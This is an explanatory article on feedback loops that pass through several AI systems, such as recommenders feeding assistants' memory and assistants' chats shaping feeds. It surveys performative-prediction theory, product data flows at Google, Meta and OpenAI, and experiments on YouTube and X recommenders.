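# Feedback loops across AI systems: when one system's influence on a person becomes another system's data

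## What is a feedback loop that runs through several AI systems?

In a feedback loop, a system's output later becomes part of its input. For example, a recommender, which chooses and ranks the videos, posts, products or adverts a person sees, learns from clicks that depend on what it showed. A cross-system loop passes through two or more separate AI systems, with people in between. One system changes what people do, and a second system learns from the record of what they did. The second system's output then influences what people do, which changes the first system's data.

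Suppose a viewer has no particular interest in cold-water swimming. A video recommender starts to place swimming videos high in her feed, perhaps because they hold the attention of people with similar histories, and she watches a few dozen of them. She also uses an assistant, a conversational or writing system that runs on a large language model, and has given it access to her watch history. The assistant records swimming as one of her interests because of those videos. When she asks for ideas for a weekend away, it suggests a lake with a winter swimming club. She looks up the club and watches two more videos about it. The recommender did not itself prompt these new views, so in its data they look like independent evidence that she likes the topic.

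The other standing case concerns text. A man drafts an article with a language model's help, keeps much of its phrasing and perhaps some of its slant, and publishes the result under his own name. Developers of other models collect the article from the web and train their models on it as human writing. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortest version of this loop, in which an organisation generates articles with a language model and those articles become training data for an updated version of the same model. With several developers, the loop is longer. Model A's phrasing enters model B, people write with B, and some of their texts end up in A's next training set.

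Both cases depend on a trace, which is any record of behaviour that a system can read later, such as a watch history, a click, a chat or a published text. A trace shows what a person did but usually not why. Recommenders and ranking systems nonetheless often treat observed actions as revealed preferences, as *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) points out. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish two effects of a recommendation. It may change a person's actual interests, or it may change only the measurements, since the time someone spends on a piece of content depends on what the recommender offered. The viewer's watch history could fill up with videos about cold water even if she remained indifferent to it, and an assistant that sees only the history could not tell whether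 her interests had changed.

### Prediction that changes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical treatment of such effects. The paper calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In its main example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper also lists recommendations, which shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

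Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution, D. Performative prediction replaces D with D(θ), the distribution of data that results once people live with the decisions of a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts). The relevant error is the model's expected loss on data from D(θ), so θ affects the loss through both the model's predictions and the data used to test them.

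A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the consequence. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and an outcome occurs with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. μ is the strength of the link between feature and outcome without any model, θ is the strength the model predicts, and ε is how much the prediction changes the outcome. If ε is zero, the best model has θ = μ. If ε is positive, each round of retraining sets θ to μ plus ε times the previous θ, and θ settles at μ/(1 − ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, θ settles at 0.25, which is 25% higher than μ.

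At that resting point the model is well calibrated because outcomes have shifted to match its predictions, so a check against new data would reveal no problem. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining returns the same parameters. The parameter that gives the lowest error is higher still, at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33 with the same numbers, because a stronger push makes the outcomes easier to predict. Good accuracy on current behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system has found a preference that existed before the system did.

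With two systems, the data depend on both models, so D(θ) becomes D(θ₁, θ₂). *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners that share a single distribution, such as hedge funds that all forecast the same prices and move them by trading on the forecasts. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives each learner its own distribution, which still depends on everyone's models. This is a closer fit for a recommender and an assistant, because the recommender's data record viewing and the assistant's record conversations, but both depend on what both systems did. However, the paper assumes that every learner knows the others' parameters, which a video platform and an assistant's developer rarely would.

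The original framework also requires a model to produce the same data each time it is deployed. But a viewer who has spent the winter watching swimming videos has arguably changed since autumn, so the same feed may affect her differently. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stateful" variant in which the next distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution.

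Kehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the field is still largely theoretical. They know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models and observing the response to each. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add a simulated reaction to it. The notation D(θ₁, θ₂) therefore describes a possible feedback loop precisely, but does not show whether one exists between any two actual products.

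### Direct and hidden loops

Engineers at Google ran into the problem in practice some years before the formal work. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes direct feedback loops from hidden ones.

In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. Predictive policing is a much-discussed example, and *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) summarises a simulation of it by Ensign and colleagues. Each day the simulated system sends officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers discover crimes in those districts, their reports go back into the system, and the system sends officers to the same districts again. After enough rounds, the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical record. The loop is complete, but it is simulated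 and involves only one system.

In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page where one system selects the products to show and another selects the related reviews. Improving the product system changes what visitors click, including which reviews they click. The review system adapts to those clicks, and its new selections change how visitors respond to the products. A hidden loop can also connect systems owned by different companies. If two investment companies each use a model to predict the stock market, an improvement or a bug in one model can change the bidding and buying of the other. Sculley and colleagues offer both examples as illustrations, without measurements.

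In practice, direct and hidden loops differ in who holds the records. With a direct loop, the developer has a log of what the system showed and a log of what came back, and can at least compare them. Sculley and colleagues mention two remedies that rely on having both logs: some randomness in what the system shows, or a portion of data that the model cannot influence. With a hidden loop, each developer has only some of the records. The video platform in the swimming case has no record that an assistant proposed the lake, and the assistant's developer may have a list of watched videos that doesn't show which ones the viewer searched for and which appeared without a search.

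Sculley and colleagues add a complication that they call undeclared consumers. One team's model writes its output to a file or a log, and another team uses that output as an input without telling the first. A watch history is close to being a model's output, because the recommender chose most of what the person could have watched. Loops of either kind are harder to notice when models update rarely, because the loops build up gradually.

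### Weights, memory and context

For one system's influence to reach another, the second system has to store it somewhere. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in language models, lists three places: the model's weights, an external memory, and the context window, which is the text the model processes as it produces an answer.

Context is the shortest-lived of these. If the viewer pastes a list of recently watched videos into a chat, the list can affect every answer until the conversation ends or the text no longer fits in the context window, but it does not change the model's weights.

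Assistant memory lasts longer. It consists of stored facts and inferences about a user ("enjoys cold-water swimming") which the assistant retrieves and places in the context when they seem relevant. An entry can persist across conversations until the product drops it, the user deletes it or a later entry replaces it. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, describes external stores of this kind as explicit, inspectable and updatable outside the model's weights. In principle, then, someone could find the swimming entry and delete it, but the entry might not record where it came from.

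Weights are the model's parameters, θ in the notation above. Information that enters them lasts as long as that version of the model is in use, and possibly longer if the successor trains on the same texts or on the older model's output. It is also very hard to locate within the weights, and *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's birthday. The survey adds that methods for making a model forget are still immature and that each new fact would require further training. For these reasons, it says, most deployed agents keep what they remember in external stores. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes intermediate designs, in which developers attach small trainable modules to a model whose own weights stay frozen.

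In the second case, one system's influence literally becomes another system's "training data". The text of the article goes into a training set, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights a little in response, and the adjusted model serves everyone who uses it. The common phrase "training data" is only loosely right for assistant memory, because no optimisation takes place and θ doesn't change. The stored sentence affects one user's answers, it can do so within minutes of the viewing, and deleting it removes the direct effect. A loop through memory can therefore repeat many times between two releases of a model, while a loop through weights repeats only as often as the model is retrained. The loop through weights also reaches strangers, whereas the one through memory stays with one person unless she passes the result on.

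Theorems about repeated retraining do not directly cover a system that never retrains. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) offers a more suitable framework, which models the AI system and each user as coupled dynamical systems. Each has an internal state, a rule for how inputs change that state, and a rule for how the state produces outputs, and the outputs of one are inputs to the other. In the paper's small example, the user's state is an attention span, which halves at every step and then rises by the quality of the video just recommended. The time spent watching is attention multiplied by quality. In this framework, an assistant's memory is part of the system's state. So is the profile that a recommender keeps for each viewer, which recent clicks can change without any change to the recommender's weights.

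### The links in the chain

For either standing case to form a circle, all of the following must hold.

1. The first system changes what a person does. The viewer watches videos that she would otherwise have skipped, or the writer publishes phrasing and opinions that he would not have reached alone. If the recommender merely anticipated a taste she already had, there is no push to pass on.

2. The behaviour leaves a trace that the second system can read. This takes a permission, a data connection between products, or a crawler that collects public text.

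3. The second system handles the trace as the person's own interest or the person's own writing. An assistant that discounted views from automatic recommendations, or a developer who filtered out machine-drafted text, would weaken the push at this point.

4. The trace changes the second system's output. A memory entry that the assistant never retrieves does nothing, and one article among billions of documents may have no effect that anyone could detect.

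5. That output changes what people do. The viewer has to act on the suggestion about the lake, and users of the second model have to keep some of its wording.

6. The changed behaviour reaches the first system's data and alters its output. Pagan and colleagues make the same requirement for a single system: an outcome that a decision has influenced forms a loop only if the system uses that outcome again.

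If the first five links hold but the last one fails, the recommender influences the assistant and that influence goes no further. It may still be important, but it cannot build on itself. If the last link also holds, the loop is closed, and whether the original push grows or fades depends on how strong the links are.

Direct evidence of complete feedback loops is scarce, even for a single recommender and its users. Pedreschi and colleagues found that the available data typically show what users chose, but not which recommendations they had seen beforehand or how often platforms retrain. They call for longitudinal records of the recommendations, the reactions and the retraining in each cycle. To study a loop through two systems, a researcher would need such records from both, matched to the same people.

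## Which deployed products pass one AI system's traces to another?

Any crawler can collect the writer's article from the open web, so it can reach a second system without any special arrangement. The viewer's watch history is private, so it reaches an assistant only if a product passes it on. Several products now do this or something close to it. Google's assistant can read a user's YouTube history, Meta's recommenders learn from conversations with Meta's assistant, and people who switch between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can transfer one assistant's memory of them to the next.

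The evidence for these routes comes mostly from the companies' own help pages, launch posts and privacy policies. A launch post is strong evidence that a route exists, because the company is describing a feature it wants people to use. A privacy policy is weaker evidence, because it may cover uses the company has not begun. These documents contain no figures on how often a passed trace alters an answer or a ranking, or on what users do afterwards.

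### From a recommender to an assistant

Personal Intelligence, a feature of Google's assistant Gemini, comes closest to the swimming example. Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026) announced the feature on 14 January as a beta for paying subscribers in the United States. It connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini. The connections are off by default, and users choose which apps to link. By late October, Google was extending the beta to eligible users everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, according to ETV Bharat's *How To Turn Off Personalised AI* (2026).

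Besides YouTube, the recommenders involved include Discover, a feed of articles that Google selects without a query. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Discover among the "Search services" that a user can connect.

A person's records are far too long for a model to read in full. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives Gemini 3's context window as one million tokens (words or pieces of words) and notes that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Gemini therefore searches the records when the user asks a question. Part of the search relies on dense retrieval, which converts queries and stored items into lists of numbers so that items with similar meanings have similar numbers. A question about a weekend away can then bring up a hotel booking that doesn't contain the word "weekend". A further step, which Google calls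 "context packing", selects from the relevant information and condenses it to fit the context window.

In Venkatachary's example, a user asks Gemini for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the trip and looks for past restaurant reservations that indicate the user's tastes. It then uses photos, emails, earlier Gemini chats, Search queries and YouTube history to make its recommendations.

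If the viewer in the swimming case asked Gemini for a weekend trip idea, the same process could find several dozen swimming videos and pack a short statement about swimming into the context. Venkatachary does not say whether the packed material records how each video came to play. If it does not, Gemini cannot give less weight to videos that played from the top of a feed. Woodward promises that Gemini will try to cite the connected sources it used, which would show the viewer that the idea came from her YouTube history but not why the videos were there. Google acknowledges that the feature can get people's interests wrong.

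Packed text disappears with the conversation, but other data lasts longer. Google uses data from connected apps to create what it calls personal insights about the user, and it counts that data as part of the user's Gemini activity. Disconnecting YouTube or deleting videos from the watch history does not delete that activity, and a deletion in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini. An inference from a video could therefore remain for some time after the viewer has removed the video from her history.

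Data from connected apps can also reach the model's weights, though more slowly. If the Keep Activity setting is on, Google trains its generative models on users' prompts, Gemini's responses, and the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini drew from connected apps to answer. Google does not train directly on Gmail, Drive and the other Workspace apps, on Wallet, or on the images and audio in a Photos library. However, it adds that the "summary" of a short email may be the email itself, which blurs the distinction. The listed exclusions do not include YouTube or Search history. This does not establish that Google trains on raw watch histories, but YouTube viewers lack the assurance that Gmail users have.

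Training of this kind would probably not teach the model that one particular woman likes cold water. Woodward says that Google first filters or obfuscates personal data, and that it wants Gemini to learn how to find a licence plate number, not the number itself. The model could still learn a general habit, such as treating frequent viewing as a preference, and that would affect people who never connected YouTube.

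In October 2026 Google also changed its privacy policy to let data from connected apps shape adverts. The policy had previously ruled out personalised adverts based on the contents of Drive, Gmail or Photos. The Indian Express' *Google’s AI personalisation could mean more targeted ads based on user data* reports that a revision of 16 October makes an exception for users who share those contents with another Google service that supports personalised adverts. Search Engine Journal's *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* reports that Google has begun testing adverts for users of Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. The summaries and inferences that shape an answer there may also help to select the adverts. Advertisers do not see the underlying emails or photos, and Google excludes race, religion, sexual orientation and health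 as grounds for personalised adverts.

*Googles Datenschutzerklärung und Werbung* quotes a Google statement from the same day that goes further and provides for using connected data to personalise "other Google experiences". The phrase is broad enough to cover YouTube's recommendations, but it does not name them.

### From an assistant to a recommender

Meta passes data in the opposite direction. Meta (2025) announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* that, from 16 December 2025, people's voice and text conversations with its AI features would help select the posts, reels and adverts they see. More than a billion people were using its assistant, Meta AI, each month. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and adverts for boots. Meta compares the chat to posting a reel about hiking or liking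 a page about it.

Meta does not use conversations about religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show adverts, but it makes no such commitment about choosing which posts and reels to show. Conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp do not influence a person's other Meta accounts unless she has linked WhatsApp to them in Accounts Center. Meta was introducing the change in "most regions" but did not name them.

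Google's connections are off until a user turns them on, but Meta's is on by default. Meta's advert preferences and feed controls let users adjust the resulting feed, but do not stop Meta from using their conversations with the assistant to shape it. The lack of an opt-out is a central complaint in *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. EPIC and 35 other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to investigate Meta's plan and suspend it in the meantime.

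Their legal case rests partly on a 2020 order that the Commission secured against Facebook, which requires the company to assess the privacy risks of any new or modified practice. They also call the plan deceptive, because people reasonably expect that a private chat won't become advertising data without clear notice, and unfair, because users cannot reasonably avoid the resulting loss of privacy. They want opt-in consent for adults and a ban on all commercial use of minors' conversations.

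These objections concern consent and the sensitivity of what people tell chatbots, and they would apply even without a feedback loop. An opt-in rule would still affect the loop, because a person's conversations would be used for their recommendations only if they agreed. The change went ahead on the planned date.

OpenAI ran a smaller version of the same route for a few months in Sora, its app for generating and sharing AI videos. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the signals that the app might use to rank each user's personalised feed. They included likes, comments and remixes within Sora, as well as the user's ChatGPT history, though users could switch this off in the settings. The feed was an unusual recommender because everything it ranked was the output of a generative model.

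That route has closed. OpenAI ended the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026 and plans to end developers' access on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. It plans to delete the associated data after any final export period. Meanwhile, OpenAI has expanded advertising inside ChatGPT to 89 countries, according to ETV Bharat. An advert beside a chat would pass one AI system's traces to another only if the conversation informed the choice of advert.

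### From one assistant to another

Memory import is technically the simplest route, and the user does most of it by hand. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes the steps for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The user starts an import in Claude's memory settings and copies the prompt Claude supplies into ChatGPT, with ChatGPT's memory turned on. ChatGPT replies with a summary of what it has saved about her, which she pastes into Claude's import field and adds to memory. The import can take up to 24 hours, after which she can review what Claude remembers. The same procedure works for importing memory from Gemini.

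Google offers a similar tool in the other direction. Its *Make the switch* (2026), which announces the rollout across the Arab world on 27 March, describes the same process, in which users give another assistant a prompt and paste the resulting summary into Gemini. Gemini analyses the summary and saves the details for later chats. Users can also upload their complete chat history from another assistant as a ZIP file.

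A chat history preserves more evidence than a summary, which contains only the first assistant's conclusions. With the full history, a reader could in principle find where swimming first came up and see who raised it. An assistant's memory can include inferences that the user never stated, although Google describes imported memories as key facts that people have shared with other apps. Suppose ChatGPT has concluded from a few questions about wetsuits that the viewer enjoys cold-water swimming. The summary Claude receives may state this as plainly as her home town and her job, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

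This route is a weaker part of a feedback loop than the others for two reasons. The transfer happens only when the user decides to make it, so it does not repeat automatically. She can also read the summary and delete the line about swimming before she pastes it, which no one can do when a recommender's records flow into an assistant in the background.

In November 2026 Google announced that the Gemini app and AI Mode would soon share context in both directions, so a user could explore an idea in one and continue in the other without explaining it again. Users must opt in to the connection from Gemini to AI Mode, as they already did for the one from Search history to Gemini. Google also plans to add an icon below personalised answers in AI Mode that will let users view the context behind them.

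### The documented routes compared

The table includes the closed Sora route and one change Google had announced for the weeks after November 2026. "Memory" here means any personal information an assistant retrieves when it answers.

| Source system | Receiving system | What passes | Feeds | Default | Regions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, Google Search and Discover | Gemini | Saved activity and insights drawn from it | Memory; also training, through summaries and inferences, if Keep Activity is on | Off | Eligible users worldwide, except the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria | US beta from January 2026; wider by October 2026 |
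| Google's AI Mode, with connected apps | Google's advert selection | Summaries, excerpts and inferences | Ranking | Off until the user connects apps | Not offered in the EEA | Policy of 16 October 2026; adverts in testing |
| Meta AI | Facebook and Instagram feeds and adverts | Text and voice conversations | Ranking | On | "Most regions" | 16 December 2025 |
| Instagram and other Meta products | Meta AI | Posts, comments and other activity | Personalisation and training | Set by the privacy policy | None named | 16 December 2025 |
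| ChatGPT | Sora feed | Chat history | Ranking | On, with an off switch | None named | Described February 2026; ended 26 April 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants | Claude | A summary written by the first assistant | Memory | Manual import | None named | 2026 |
| Other assistants | Gemini | A summary or a full chat history | Memory | Manual import | Arab world | From 27 March 2026 |
| Gemini app and AI Mode | Each other | Context from chats and searches | Memory | Off | None named | Announced November 2026 |

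### Where the routes could form a circle

*Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares Instagram's privacy policy of 16 December 2025 with the previous version. It was written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to platforms' terms. Under the new policy, Meta may use information from across its products to personalise Meta AI, and conversations with Meta AI to personalise its other products. The policy also adds the development and improvement of Meta's AI as a purpose for which Meta may use posts, comments, conversations with its AI and information from outside partners.

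With these permissions, the swimming case could happen entirely within one company. Instagram shows the viewer reels about cold water, and she watches them. When she asks Meta AI about a weekend away, it draws on that activity and suggests the lake. She asks how cold the lake is in January. The conversation, now about swimming, becomes a signal for her feed, which shows her more reels about cold water.

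The feed can change at this point even if she never visits the lake or watches another video. Meta compares a chat about hiking to a liked page, and its announcement doesn't distinguish between topics the user raised and topics the assistant raised. If the ranking system treats both alike, it counts the assistant's suggestion as evidence of her interest. EPIC and its co-signatories cite an analyst who suggested that Meta's chatbot could increase engagement by starting conversations unprompted, based on earlier interactions. In such conversations, the chatbot would raise the first topic.

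All of this is a reading of what Meta's terms allow. The policy does not establish whether Meta AI actually considers which reels a person watched, or how much weight the feed gives to a chat. Meta may also have safeguards against counting its own suggestions. Meta has announced a working feature that uses assistant chats to shape the feed, but the terms only permit the full loop, in which the feed also influences the assistant, and no one has published an observation of it.

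Google describes the path from YouTube to Gemini more clearly than the path back. Its documents do not state that Gemini conversations alter YouTube's video recommendations. But even without a data connection, the viewer can carry the topic back herself by looking up the swimming club on YouTube.

A similar loop can form across companies. Suppose Gemini brings up swimming because of her YouTube history, the topic enters Gemini's memory of her chats, and she later imports a summary of that memory into Claude. If Claude then recommends the lake and she watches YouTube videos about it, the loop is complete, even though Anthropic and YouTube have exchanged no data. This loop depends on her acting on Claude's suggestion, whereas Meta's feed could respond to the conversation alone.

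X, the social network that shares an owner with the Grok language models, is a possible case of a circle through weights. This would require that Grok train on users' posts and that a model retaining what Grok learned rank the feed. The ranking would influence which posts people see and so, to some extent, what they write. The next version of Grok would then learn from posts that an earlier version had helped to prompt. A ranking model described as "Grok-based" may not meet the second requirement, because a developer can reuse a language model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and train it from scratch on clicks and replies. In that case, nothing Grok learned from posts would reach the feed.

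## Does what a recommender made someone watch become a "preference" in an assistant?

For a watch history to change an assistant's answer, the assistant must have access to the history, infer an interest from it, store that inference or make it again when the user asks a question, and use it in the answer. Several large experiments cover the earlier steps, in which a feed influences what someone watches and the views are logged. Google has published a list of errors its assistant makes between reading the log and giving an answer, but has not published how often it makes them.

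### How much viewing does a recommender cause?

Personalised recommendations drive 75 to 95% of consumption on platforms, according to estimates that Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) cite in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. The estimates don't show how many of those views would have happened without the recommendation. A keen swimmer who clicks on a recommended swimming video might have searched for one anyway. To know what the recommender added to her viewing history, a researcher would have to compare that history with what she would have watched without recommendations, which nobody can observe.

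Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, looked for a substitute. They point out that each of the usual methods supplies only half of the comparison. Panel studies record what people watched but not what YouTube offered them, while audits, in which a bot or a volunteer clicks by a fixed rule, record the offers but not what a real person would have chosen.

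Their "counterfactual bots" were logged-in automated accounts that copied real people's viewing histories. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users and covered October 2021 to December 2022. For each of 125 histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos from the person's history, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of those three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar's top 30, and one picked at random from the homepage's top 15.

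The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. They then subtracted the score of what a rule-following bot watched from the score of what the person watched, and called the difference the person's preference. A positive difference means the person watched more partisan material than YouTube would have supplied. In their regression, the baseline difference was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar picks and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 added another 0.002 to 0.003. For someone who had watched 30 of them, that adds 0.06 to 0.09, or roughly one standard deviation. The difference was small among mostly centrist viewers.

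On average, then, letting YouTube choose led to milder political viewing than people's actual histories contain. The effect was clearest for heavy viewers of far-right content. Such viewers make up 1.12% of the full set, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues over-sampled them, drawing 93 of the 125 histories from this group. They also found that people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more partisan material than bots with the same recent history did when YouTube chose for them. They conclude that such a burst reflects a change in the person rather than an overreaction by the recommender.

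An important limitation of this design for the swimming case is that the real histories came from people using YouTube with its recommendations on, so the copying bot reproduced a mixture of their tastes and earlier recommendations. The experiment shows that following YouTube's recommendations completely would have made political viewing milder than it was, but not what the same people would have watched with only a search box. It also measured partisanship, and a recommender could moderate someone's politics while filling her history with videos about cold-water swimming.

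Even the moderating effect could mislead an assistant. A strongly partisan viewer who let YouTube choose her videos would acquire a history more moderate than her taste, and an assistant that treated that history as her preference would underestimate her partisanship. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that their results apply to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, that their panel excluded phones, and that their bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

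Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested how people responded to different recommendations. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose each next one from a menu of four, up to five videos in total. A "balanced" recommender offered two videos from each side of the debate. A "slanted" one offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that opposed it. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in all, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

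Compared with the balanced menu, the slanted menu raised the liberal share of the videos that liberal participants chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservative participants. Liu and colleagues calculate that people who clicked at random would have shifted by about 12 points in the direction of the starting video, so the contents of the menu could explain the change even if no one's tastes changed. Participants did exercise some choice, since under both menus they picked videos from their own side 4.1 to 5.3 points more often than random clicking would predict.

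Participants' opinions barely changed. The researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1, and their experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons of the two menus showed no significant effect. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted menu moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos, and some watched a sequence that grew steadily more extreme. Liu and colleagues again report no substantial effect on attitudes.

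These results are reassuring about radicalisation, at least over a single session, but less so about assistants. Two participants could leave the experiment with the same opinion about the minimum wage but different watch histories, because one saw three matching videos on each menu and the other saw two. An assistant that treated those histories as preferences would infer that the participants' preferences differed. The results mostly fit the case Pagan and colleagues describe, in which a recommendation changes the measurements but not the person's interests. However, an assistant would normally have far more than 23 minutes of history, and a longer record might correct the inference.

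The experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest to the swimming case, because it added videos to people's watch histories that they had not chosen to watch. They recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos and kept the study's browser extension long enough. In the first week, the extension only recorded what YouTube recommended and what people watched. In the second and third weeks, for 430 of the participants, it also played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes while the browser was open. In the fourth week, it went back to only recording.

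In the first week, news made up 7.9% of this group's recommendations and 4.5% of the videos they watched. In the fourth and final week, after the background videos had stopped, it made up 19.0% of recommendations and 8.7% of viewing. That week, the group watched 0.25 more news videos per active day than the control group. News made up 18.7% of viewing in the middle weeks, but the background videos may have inflated that figure, so the fourth week is more reliable. For most participants, the fourth week coincided with Christmas or New Year, which may have reduced their interest in news.

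YouTube's recommender had evidently treated the background videos as a sign of interest, and people then watched more of what it offered them. The randomised experiment therefore showed a complete feedback loop, though the loop ran through only one AI system and the researchers started it. A separate group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and their viewing did not change detectably. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the extra news viewing had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

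A few views were enough to change the recommendations. Before the main experiment, Yu and colleagues tested the method on 8,600 bots that replayed real people's viewing histories, with a median length of 51 videos. Adding one news video raised the share of news in the recommendations to 1.27 times its previous level, and adding twenty raised it to 2.90 times. By this standard, the viewer's few dozen swimming videos would be a strong signal, at least if her history were equally short.

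### Which traces outlast the feed?

An assistant may read a trace weeks or years after the recommender prompted it, so how long the trace lasts matters. A recommender can discount old behaviour. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this with bots that copied 30 videos from a heavy consumer of far-right content and then switched to the history of a centrist viewer. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar was indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still included a few far-right videos 90 videos later. When the bots began with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the homepage took longer to change but the sidebar did not.

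But the log still contains the old views unless the user or the platform deletes them. YouTube's sidebar could stop recommending swimming by April, while an assistant that searched the full history in November would find every video from the previous winter. Whether it then brought up swimming would depend on how it treated old records. Venkatachary acknowledges that Google's assistant tends to mix up timelines, which suggests that it sometimes has trouble accounting for the age of a record.

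Some actions that a recommender prompts last longer than a view because they change the person's account. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active users of X in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* gives the sample as 4,965 people. The study was in effect two experiments, because the researchers switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

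Gauthier and colleagues report that switching the algorithm on made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Users were also more active on the platform and followed more accounts run by conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on users' views or on which accounts they followed, according to a summary from Nature Asia.

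Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by noting that people who had followed activist accounts under the algorithm kept following them after it was switched off. A chronological feed mostly shows posts from accounts the user follows, so it would still show some of what the algorithm had introduced. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects. The result from X suggests this may be because users had already made lasting changes to their accounts before the experiments began.

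A second AI system could reasonably treat following an account as stronger evidence of a preference than watching a video. A video can play because it was next in line, but a user must choose to follow an account and can unfollow it at any time. On X, some of these follows would not have happened without the algorithm. An assistant with access to the list of followed accounts would see a stable, apparently voluntary interest and could not tell that a feed had prompted it. By then the interest may well have become real. Unlike the YouTube experiments, the X experiment found changes in opinions as well as behaviour, although it found no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that party identity may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

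During the 2024 US election campaign, Piccardi and colleagues varied how many posts hostile to democratic norms or to the other party appeared in people's feeds on X. The Decoder reports that participants who saw fewer such posts spent less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. Likes and viewing time are common inputs to a user profile, so the same person would have looked more or less engaged depending on the feed. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautions against generalising from the size of the effects, because the experiment measured them over a short period at the most heated stage of the campaign.

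### Why a log mixes taste with exposure

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call the general problem algorithmic confounding. It occurs when a platform models people's behaviour without accounting for the recommendations that influenced it. The behaviour reflects both people's tastes and what they were shown, but the model attributes all of it to taste.

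Suppose the feed offers the viewer 300 swimming videos and 50 cooking videos, and she watches 10% of the swimming videos and 20% of the cooking videos. Her history then contains 30 swimming videos and 10 cooking videos. Judged by that history alone, she seems to like swimming three times as much as cooking, but she was twice as likely to watch a video she was offered if it was about cooking. The number of views is the number of offers multiplied by the rate at which she accepts them, so someone who knows only the views cannot work out the rate.

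Position in the list has a similar effect. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, each user has a fixed utility for every item, V = P + Q, where P is the part she can anticipate and Q is the part she cannot. She picks the item with the highest value of P × n^(−0.8), where n is its position in the recommender's list. An item in tenth place counts for about 16% of what it would in first place, so she chooses the tenth item over the first only if she expects to like it more than six times as much.

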